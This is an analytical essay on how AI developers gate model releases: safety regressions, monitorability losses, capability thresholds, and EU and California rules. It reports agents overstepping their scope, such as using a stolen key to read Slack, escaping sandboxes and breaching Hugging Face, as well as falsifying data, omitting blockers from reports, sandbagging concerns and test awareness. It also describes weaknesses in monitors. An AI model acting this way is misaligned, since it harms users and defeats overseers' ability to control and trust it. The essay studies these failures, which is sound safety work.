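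The evidence needed here is a test of the whole product, with safeguards on, for both the old and new models. A filter that was already running before the update may catch some of the additional failures, but it was also catching some of the old ones, so users can still end up worse off. OpenAI published no such comparison for sexual content. Its safeguards are also part of ChatGPT, so they may not protect people who use the model through another company's app.

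An offline test of GPT-5.3 Instant showed bad responses on self-harm increasing by roughly a third. OpenAI relied instead on live tests, which showed no increase but had error bars so wide that they could easily have missed one of that size. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch and look into why the two kinds of test disagreed.

### Launch requirements without published numbers

Both companies have requirements that a model must meet before launch. In each of the five Flash cards from Gemini 3 Flash onwards, Google states that the model met the "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which were set by a team of experts and sound like an absolute floor in a high-stakes domain. OpenAI refers to "safety launch requirements" when discussing GPT-5.2's answers to self-harm prompts with images, and describes GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, as "within requirements for this type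 of model". The cards for the Flash models and GPT-5.2 do not give the numbers behind these requirements.

On OpenAI's image test, the self-harm score fell from 97.6% for GPT-5 Thinking to 93.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then recovered only to 94.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI examined the failures by hand, found that some were grader errors, and concluded that the model met the requirement. Outsiders don't know the required score or the corrected one, so they can't tell by how much the model passed.

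Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model's automated violation rate rose by more than five points on both text and images, so the council can't have been bound by a rule that blocks, for example, any five-point rise. It may have had a looser limit, or a strict one that it could waive after manual review. The model cards are compatible with either. Developers normally publish cards only for models they release, so the cards don't show how many candidates failed.

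## Three OpenAI decisions in autumn 2026

GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare publicly known case of a model that failed its release tests. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch the model in October because of its results on safety tests. OpenAI had released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Astra is OpenAI's name for its most capable models, and Sol is a cheaper line. All three Astra models were expected to bring gains in capability, but each did worse than the model before it in at least one domain that matters for safety.

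These domains concern agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. An agent can delete data or send it to the wrong place before anyone notices. Developers therefore test whether an agent stays within its authorised scope (the task and permissions the user gave it), whether it reports honestly on what it did, and whether a monitoring system can tell when the agent misbehaves.

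### GPT-6 Astra: better behaviour, weaker monitoring

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a new set of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. The table shows how often each model failed.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way past a warning or access block | 64% | 19% |
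| Attacks a planted target outside its assignment | 55.4% | 0% |
| Does not mention that its search tool is broken | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Causes an unauthorised or harmful outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |

These are large improvements, and OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training GPT-6 Astra, so the model can't have been trained on them. The exact figures are less certain. On the planted-target test, OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as 55.4% at launch and 59.6% on a slightly updated version less than three weeks later. On the broken search tool, the gap between the models was about tenfold in the launch results and nearly fiftyfold in the figures above, which OpenAI published later in September.

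OpenAI also ran a deployment simulation, in which both models used simulated tools to redo the last step of 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Another model, called a monitor, read the agent's written reasoning and graded the result for severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at that level and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, and neither received a 4. If the two models were equally likely to trigger each flag, a split this favourable to GPT-6 Astra would occur less than one time in a thousand.

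Milder flags also fell overall, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but flags for searching for credentials (passwords and access keys) became more frequent. In one of the severity-3 cases, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A separate gate on credential searches might have blocked a model that was much safer by the total count.

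Outside testers were more cautious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave GPT-6 Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. It scored 0% on OpenAI's planted-target test, which also measures staying within scope. The institute did not report a rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its result can be checked against an absolute floor but cannot be used to tell whether GPT-6 Astra regressed.

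Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

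The regression OpenAI itself highlighted was in monitoring, where GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become a substantially less reliable guide to whether the model was misbehaving. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the launch, two points below the claim that the model is better aligned.

OpenAI gave a compensatory reason for releasing GPT-6 Astra despite the loss. The model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions, which made the company confident in the release. OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model with tools. It regards a model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

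That trade can be reasonable, but its two sides are not independent, because the monitor that counted the 34 and 73 flags worked by reading the models' reasoning. Suppose it misses 10% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious actions. The 73 flags then imply about 81 serious actions, of which 8 went unseen. If the monitor missed about 19% of GPT-6 Astra's serious actions, nearly double that rate, the same number would go unseen, even though the total would have fallen by about half, from 81 to 42. The monitor would have to miss 58% of GPT-6 Astra's serious actions for the totals to be equal. That seems unlikely for actions as conspicuous as deleting data, and results from the tests in the table that score a model's actions regardless of its written reasoning also suggest an improvement. GPT-6 Astra probably did behave better in the situations OpenAI tested, but it is harder to say how much better.

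Awareness of being tested raises a similar doubt. In the Codex simulation, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed it, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. This comparison is useful evidence, but it excludes only awareness that the models put into words.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: more capable and less restrained

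OpenAI stopped the next Astra model, GPT-6.1 Astra, less than four weeks later. People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Explaining the decision, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within authorised scope and one about reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). According to Reuters, she said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

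Jain described a trade-off, since the model was also less "lazy" than GPT-6 Astra, meaning it was less likely to give up early or hand back half-finished work. But OpenAI had written in September that misaligned behaviour in coding generally comes from overeagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Training an agent to be more persistent could easily strengthen both.

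A capability score can even count the resulting violations as progress. Suppose 10 of 100 test tasks contain a barrier that only the user may lift, such as a rule against deploying unreviewed code. A cautious agent finishes 81 of the other 90 tasks and stops to ask at all 10 barriers. A more persistent agent also finishes 81 of the 90, then completes 8 of the remaining 10 by bypassing the barriers without permission. If the benchmark only checks whether the work got done, the cautious agent scores 81 and the persistent agent scores 89, with the eight-point gain coming entirely from unauthorised actions.

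Losses in scope and honesty also make each other worse. A user who learns that an agent has exceeded its permissions can often undo the damage. Suppose an agent oversteps in 2% of tasks and fails to report 10% of those cases, which leaves 20 hidden violations in 10,000 tasks. If the rate of overstepping doubles, there are 40, and if the unreported share doubles as well, there are 80. This assumes that the two failures are unrelated, but an agent that has overstepped may be more likely than usual to leave it out of its report.

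Blocking this model did relatively little harm. Users kept GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old and better in both domains where the new model had regressed. This is a much easier case for a no-regression rule than ChatGPT's rollback in 2025, when the version that OpenAI restored was itself too sycophantic. Users waited two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra, depending on when in October it would have launched. OpenAI also kept releasing other models from the same generation, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, came out on October 26.

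The decision is consistent with OpenAI's May 2025 promise to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. It is also stronger evidence that OpenAI takes that promise seriously than published test results are, because the company gave up a more capable model.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: obstacles left out of reports

The November release brought large gains in capability at a much lower cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. On a science benchmark, the gain was 9 points.

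OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

OpenAI's test for this kind of failure is called "blocker deception". A blocker is anything that prevents an agent from doing part of its task. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five quarterly reports and one of the files is missing. The agent can say so, or it can summarise the other four and present the result as complete. Every sentence in that summary may be true, but the user wrongly believes it covers all five reports, and may send it to a client or base a decision on it.

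The blocker deception test was fairly new. In the original September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a different test of honesty in coding, which looked for false claims about completed actions, checks or tool access. GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from October 7, lists blocker deception. That was about a week after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have added the test because of what it learned from that model, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

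OpenAI added instructions to Codex to mitigate the problem, which substantially reduced the omissions. They could still be more frequent than before, however. If the new model omits obstacles twice as often as its predecessor, the instructions must remove half of the omissions to cancel the regression, or two-thirds if it omits them three times as often. A fair comparison would give the old model the same instructions.

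For the September results, OpenAI also tested each model on the simulated office tasks with a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's rate was 3.4% without it. These results suggest that instructions made up for much of the older model's weakness, but that better training did considerably more.

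The ChatGPT safeguards and the Codex instructions don't cover other companies' products, and OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 through its API from the first day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its refusals, had also regressed. On five sets of known jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra had resisted between 91.5% and 98.3% of attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted between 5.8% and 59.0%, although attackers had designed those prompts to beat earlier models. A model moderately less resistant than GPT-6 Astra could therefore still be far more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model people were using in August.

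OpenAI responded by adjusting where both GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with reporting the problem plainly and describes it as partly mitigated. OpenAI found a loss in one domain and made a change before release, which is close to what a gate is supposed to produce. Stricter refusals may also lead to more needless ones. In September, OpenAI had noted that some of the high jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, might reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

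Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports a different complaint from some early users, who saw GPT-6.2 get stuck in loops or declare tasks finished too early. OpenAI thought some of them had missed its last-minute improvements. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to roughly the same fault of stopping too early. OpenAI may have given up some persistence to get a model that respects its limits, but a handful of early reviews is weak evidence for that.

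### A limit on monitoring losses, without a number

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to situations outside its training. It did not specify the limit, but said it would share more about its approach in the coming months.

The promise resembles a no-regression rule with a non-inferiority margin. To apply it, OpenAI would have to choose a measure as well as the size of the margin, because it tests monitoring in several ways and GPT-6 Astra's results did not all move in the same direction. It would also need a fixed baseline, such as GPT-6 Astra or an older model that was easier to monitor. Otherwise, small losses could add up from one release to the next, as needless refusals did in Google's Flash models.

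The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, tested the promise within eleven weeks. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes from the GPT-6.2 card, the model was again harder to monitor than its predecessor in some tests, and showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. OpenAI released it. Outsiders can't tell whether the loss of monitorability was within the limit, the company thought it had good enough evidence of other kinds, or the company had not yet set a limit.

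Critics had objected to the trade from the start. The news site Transformer called GPT-6 Astra very hard to monitor or control, and quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, saying he was very worried that the model was deliberately doing badly on safety-related tasks it didn't like. Williams is only one employee, and the UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage of safety research in its own tests. But deliberate underperformance is among the hardest failures to rule out, because it can look identical to accidental poor work.

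Mowshowitz objects to the comparison itself. He expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads GPT-6.2's similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. He writes that OpenAI doesn't seem to have a plan to reverse the decline in monitoring. He accepts, though, that monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. OpenAI does describe research on the problem, including monitoring methods that don't depend on written reasoning, but admits real uncertainty about whether this will succeed.

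His argument about scores is plausible, and Apollo's caution about GPT-6 Astra supports it, but it proves less than it seems to. If better awareness of tests makes every good result suspect, no result could count in a new model's favour, and OpenAI's tests would be useless for deciding anything. They clearly weren't useless in September, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed them. A more moderate conclusion is that bad results on these tests deserve more weight than good ones.

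### Looking for one rule behind the three decisions

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improved | Capability, honesty, staying within scope | Capability, persistence | Capability, cost, conduct in simulated workplace tasks |
| What got worse | Monitoring | Honesty about its actions, staying within scope | Mentioning obstacles, jailbreak resistance, monitoring in some tests |
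| Mitigation | Automated monitoring of all outside use with tools | Not known | Instructions in Codex, adjusted refusals |
| Decision | Released September 3 | Withheld in late September | Released November 17 |

A strict no-regression rule in every safety domain would have blocked all three models, so OpenAI can't have been following one. It also didn't simply release whatever was more capable, because it would then have released GPT-6.1 Astra. An aggregate score that gives enough weight to harm could produce all three decisions, but with freely chosen weights it could also produce almost any other pattern.

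A no-regression rule that covers only authorised scope fits better. GPT-6 Astra improved on scope, GPT-6.1 Astra got worse, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about the same or better. Under this rule, OpenAI lets a model become harder to supervise as long as its conduct doesn't get worse. But Jain named honesty as well as scope when she explained the September decision, and GPT-6.2 Astra regressed on one form of honesty. To cover both cases, the rule would need to allow a margin of regression on honesty that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded and GPT-6.2 Astra did not, or apply to the product after mitigation.

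Jain's reference to company standards suggests absolute floors instead. Those could also explain the three decisions. However, until September, users had GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed some of these tests more than half the time. If GPT-6.1 Astra did better than that, any floor that blocked it was higher than the standard OpenAI had applied to GPT-5.6 Sol a few months earlier. A developer can reasonably raise a floor after a good model, but if it raises the floor to the new model's level each time, it is applying a no-regression rule in practice.

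The other obvious explanation is mitigation. OpenAI may release a model with a regression when it has a workable fix and hold the model back when it doesn't. That would leave open why added instructions were good enough in November and not in September. Instructions can reduce scope violations. The confirmation policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes, and explicit wording cut GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks in the UK institute's test from 12% to 0.4%. GPT-6.1 Astra may have had a much larger problem, or OpenAI may have tried instructions and found them too weak.

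OpenAI's circumstances had also changed. In September, it had just launched its best model and could wait. By mid-November, it was presenting GPT-6.2 Astra as 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, from its competitor Anthropic, on Agents' Last Exam. Competition may have made OpenAI more willing to accept a regression, but there is no direct evidence that it did. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the GPT-6.2 launch, OpenAI instead maintains that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

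The public record isn't enough to determine which of these explanations is right, mainly because it gives the direction of GPT-6.1 Astra's two losses but not their size. The most informative figures would be the scores of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on scope and blocker deception, with and without the Codex instructions. If the two models failed to mention obstacles equally often, scope or some other form of dishonesty must have decided the September case. If GPT-6.1 Astra did so far more often, a single margin for honesty could explain both decisions.

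## Capability thresholds in laboratory frameworks and the EU code

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires safeguards. Unlike a gate on regressions, which stops a model that has become worse at something, a capability threshold can stop a model because it has improved. If a new model became much better at breaking into computer systems, the change would count as an improvement under a no-regression rule, but a threshold on cyberattack ability could delay the release. Better scores in writing or mathematics would not help, because those scores are not part of the decision.

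General progress can trigger a per-domain gate. The tests that worried OpenAI about its Astra model in August 2026 showed gains in both coding and cybersecurity. This is unsurprising because finding a bug to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it.

A developer can still release a model that has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are good enough. For every dangerous domain $d$, the rule is roughly

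$$C_d < T_d \quad \text{or} \quad R_d \le r_d$$

where $C_d$ is the model's capability, $T_d$ the threshold, $R_d$ the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and $r_d$ the highest acceptable risk. Developers describe $T_d$ in some detail but are much vaguer about $r_d$.

A developer wants a high score on a coding benchmark, but a low score is convenient on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and careless testing can easily produce one. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available settings and tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users could get out of the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This counts uncertainty against the model, whereas OpenAI cited low statistical significance to defend GPT-5.3 Instant's lower safety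 scores.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, version 2 from April 2025, has two thresholds in each of three domains. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

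| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
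| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 |

OpenAI may release a model with High capability only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development too. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient from two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. The safeguards report must list the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release or ask for more tests or safeguards, but the chief executive makes the final decision.

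A High rating no longer stops OpenAI from releasing a model to the general public. OpenAI treated its August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and released them in ChatGPT.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers help with chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on heavily. In version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

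Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. It also separates the safeguards it will adopt alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and publishes regular Risk Reports on the danger from its models. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions, except those that rest partly on marginal risk. At the highest capability levels, crossing a threshold therefore obliges Anthropic to explain itself more than to stop.

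Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to a gate. Since version 3 (September 2025), it has set "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds, which are meant to leave time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches a critical level, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Before general release, a corporate governance body must accept the safety case for every level the model has reached.

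Google DeepMind notes that some safeguards lose much of their value if other developers don't adopt them, and that its own adoption may depend on theirs. OpenAI has a narrower exception, under which it may lower its safeguards in a domain if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

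These clauses let a competitor's conduct change how much danger is acceptable, though they don't let a gain in coding offset a danger in biology. OpenAI's last condition keeps it from becoming the least careful developer, but its standard still depends partly on what the least careful developer does. Suppose an unprotected model already helps 100 attackers a year, and five other developers each relax their safeguards enough to help another five attackers. Each developer can describe its own contribution as small, but together they add 25%. Shared standards would reduce the pressure to use such exceptions, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, 2026, proposes a starting point for them.

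### How the Critical rating changed Astra's release

OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

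In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI research model had evaded the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the model as roughly the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28 and confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

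Several kinds of test supported the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that escaped a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

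The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the detailed examples are of browser software and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough and chose the more cautious answer.

The company released Astra on September 3, with several restrictions:

- Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first. A programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow.
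- The standard version refused more advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing proof-of-concept attacks, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.
- Accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk got a model that refused a broader range of requests.
- Automated monitors could interrupt a task that looked unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT or Codex might be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop.

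OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work with no direct connection to cybersecurity. Astra's gains in other domains could not offset its cyber risk, but the controls on that risk burdened users in those domains.

The threshold clearly affected the launch, but the length of the delay is hard to establish. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first announced its concerns. The company had not given a release date before then, and some of the pause in training was a response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI would probably have tightened security that summer regardless of Astra's rating.

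OpenAI also read its own rule loosely. Under the Preparedness Framework, it should "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August, the company stopped the work that fell short of its new controls, but some training on Astra continued. The rating was still provisional, but that is a weak defence because OpenAI's practice has been to treat a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. It is more reasonable to argue that the new controls were, in effect, the missing standard, but that means OpenAI wrote the standard while the model that had to meet it was already in development.

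The final judgement was that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, 8.5% of requests got past the model's own refusals. Separate classifiers may catch many of those, but OpenAI did not publish a figure for refusals and classifiers combined, or the success rate it had required. For misconduct by the model itself, the second layer of protection was monitoring, where Astra had regressed.

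### Gates before release

A release gate comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that broke into Hugging Face and was not monitoring it. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Any safeguard that depends on measured capability will be too weak if testers underestimate the model.

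OpenAI's August changes mostly affected training and internal testing. It now requires stronger isolation for software that runs model-written code, and it separates risky work from the internet so that a single breach should not be enough to reach it. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

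OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond its current Preparedness Framework, and said it would develop the framework to cover training and deployment together. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called a full safety case, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration.

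OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the most complete account, describes the company's protections during research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

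During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, Slack and the company's source code, so its own behaviour matters more. Before that stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily a monitor can follow what it is doing. These reviews are a broader gate than capability thresholds because they can stop a model that has crossed no new threshold.

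On September 20, an agent in training exploited a gap in the settings for DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. That appears to be well outside the 30-minute rule from August, unless staff had initially dismissed the alert. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

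OpenAI now has a central control that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. That helps if the September delay was technical, but much less if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding whether to give the order.

### Each risk and the overall risk in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Signatories must also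 look for other systemic risks.

For each risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests, safeguards that may fail and later gains in capability. It must then determine whether "each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable", and may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if they are.

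This combines a per-domain gate with a gate on total risk. For example, a developer might accept at most a 0.5% annual chance of catastrophe from any one risk and 1% from all of them together. A model with a 0.4% chance from each of three independent risks would pass every individual limit but fail overall, because the combined chance is about 1.2%. A model with a 0.7% chance from one risk and none from the others would pass overall but fail on that risk. Unlike an aggregate score, the overall limit cannot offset a failure on an individual risk and can only add a reason to stop.

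The code also has a provision that resembles a no-regression rule. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than an accepted reference model on relevant tests of dangerous capability, within a negligible margin of error. The new model then needs less evaluation for that risk, and the developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators. This is a sensible way to save effort on minor updates, but a model with a new dangerous skill that the comparison tests don't measure could avoid the closer examination that might reveal it.

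OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to summarise how it meets the code. The framework's top tier for cyberattacks has the same definition as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but the framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and considers monitoring after release more suitable than testing beforehand. That may be right for influence operations, which involve many messages and accounts, but it leaves little to test at a release gate.

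Developers choose their own tiers and margins under the code but must justify them to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official can therefore challenge a developer's judgment of what risk is acceptable, which no outsider can do under a purely voluntary framework.

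### What California requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It mostly regulates disclosure. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, must publish a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company:

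- defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk,
- chooses safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before release or extensive internal use,
- uses outside evaluators,
- protects unreleased models from theft,
- responds to serious safety incidents, and
- makes sure that staff follow these procedures.

When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report includes basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions, and summaries of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

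The law affects gates mainly indirectly, by requiring a developer to follow the framework it has published. It does not set a danger threshold or prohibit the release of a model that crosses one. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company can still weaken its gate by rewriting the framework, but it must do so publicly.

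OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework under SB 53 and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own practices, including those that go beyond legal requirements. The Governance Framework's top tier for cyberattacks includes no instruction to halt development. The rule that OpenAI read loosely in August therefore comes from the Preparedness Framework, which it has not designated.

### How binding the gates are

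Astra's delay shows that a capability threshold can hold up a release, cost a company money and restrict what it sells. But a developer whose model has crossed a threshold can usually proceed by judging its own safeguards adequate, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" gives outsiders little basis for disagreeing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, considered version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism still applied to Astra, because OpenAI is supposed to identify an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and its explanation of the release decision did not include any.

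Some vagueness is hard to avoid because nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented cyberattack as precisely as a failure rate on 5,000 health questions, and a made-up probability would be no improvement. A developer could still publish the test results it requires for launch, such as the share of jailbreaks that must fail or how quickly a monitor must catch an attack. Those numbers would make it much harder to lower the standard after seeing the results, though they would not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable.

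The developer also usually assesses its own model. Suppose a company correctly reports that its model poses low risk, but the risk is low only because the model is not yet very capable. The company passes the rule at the start of this section because $C_d$ is low, however weak its evidence on safeguards is. This basis for passing is fragile because capability rises with almost every release. If the company's methods can't detect a higher risk, it could still report low risk after the risk has risen.

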